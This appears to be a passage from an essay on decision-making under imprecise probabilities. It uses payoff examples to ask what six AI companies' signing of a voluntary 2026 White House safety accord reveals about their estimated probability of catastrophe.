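On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary.

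An observer can infer something about how probable a company thinks catastrophe is from its decision to sign the accord. The accord adds checks to development but lets it continue, so signing is more like building the shelter than like slowing down. Suppose the audits lower a company's payoff by 1 in either state and have a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, which raises its payoff in the dangerous state by 5 on average. If continuing is worth 100 in the safe state and 0 in the dangerous one, as before, signing is worth 99 and 4. Signing is at least as good as refusing if $p$ is at least 0.2, so under any of the three rules, a company that signs has an interval whose upper end is at least 0.2.

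If we add 2 to both payoffs from signing, for the goodwill of the White House or a better chance of avoiding stricter laws, those payoffs become 101 and 6. Signing is then better than refusing in either state, so the signature gives no information about $p$.

An observer would therefore need to know what the companies expected to gain from signing, whether they were weighing the effects on humanity or on their own business, and what would have happened to a company that refused. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, so a company that refused may not have been able to carry on as before. Because six companies signed together, each also had to consider what the others would do, which the simple menu leaves out.

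It is also unclear whose belief the signature would reveal. A company's decision may be a compromise between executives, directors and investors with different probabilities. People with very different views of the danger could evidently welcome the accord. Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". The White House adviser David Sacks praised it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

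The observer would learn more from the options the companies turned down. Suppose each company could also have accepted a stricter accord, under which auditors could block a release, at a cost of 10 in either state and a saving of 40 in a catastrophe. The strict version pays 90 without a catastrophe and 30 with one. Leaving goodwill aside, the actual accord is then the best of the three options if $p$ is between 0.2 and about 0.257. If a company that follows Gamma-maximin chose the actual accord from this menu, the upper end of its interval would have to lie in that range. Under E-admissibility or maximality, the interval could still run from 0 to 1, unless the company had said it would *refuse* the strict version and not just that it preferred to sign the actual one.
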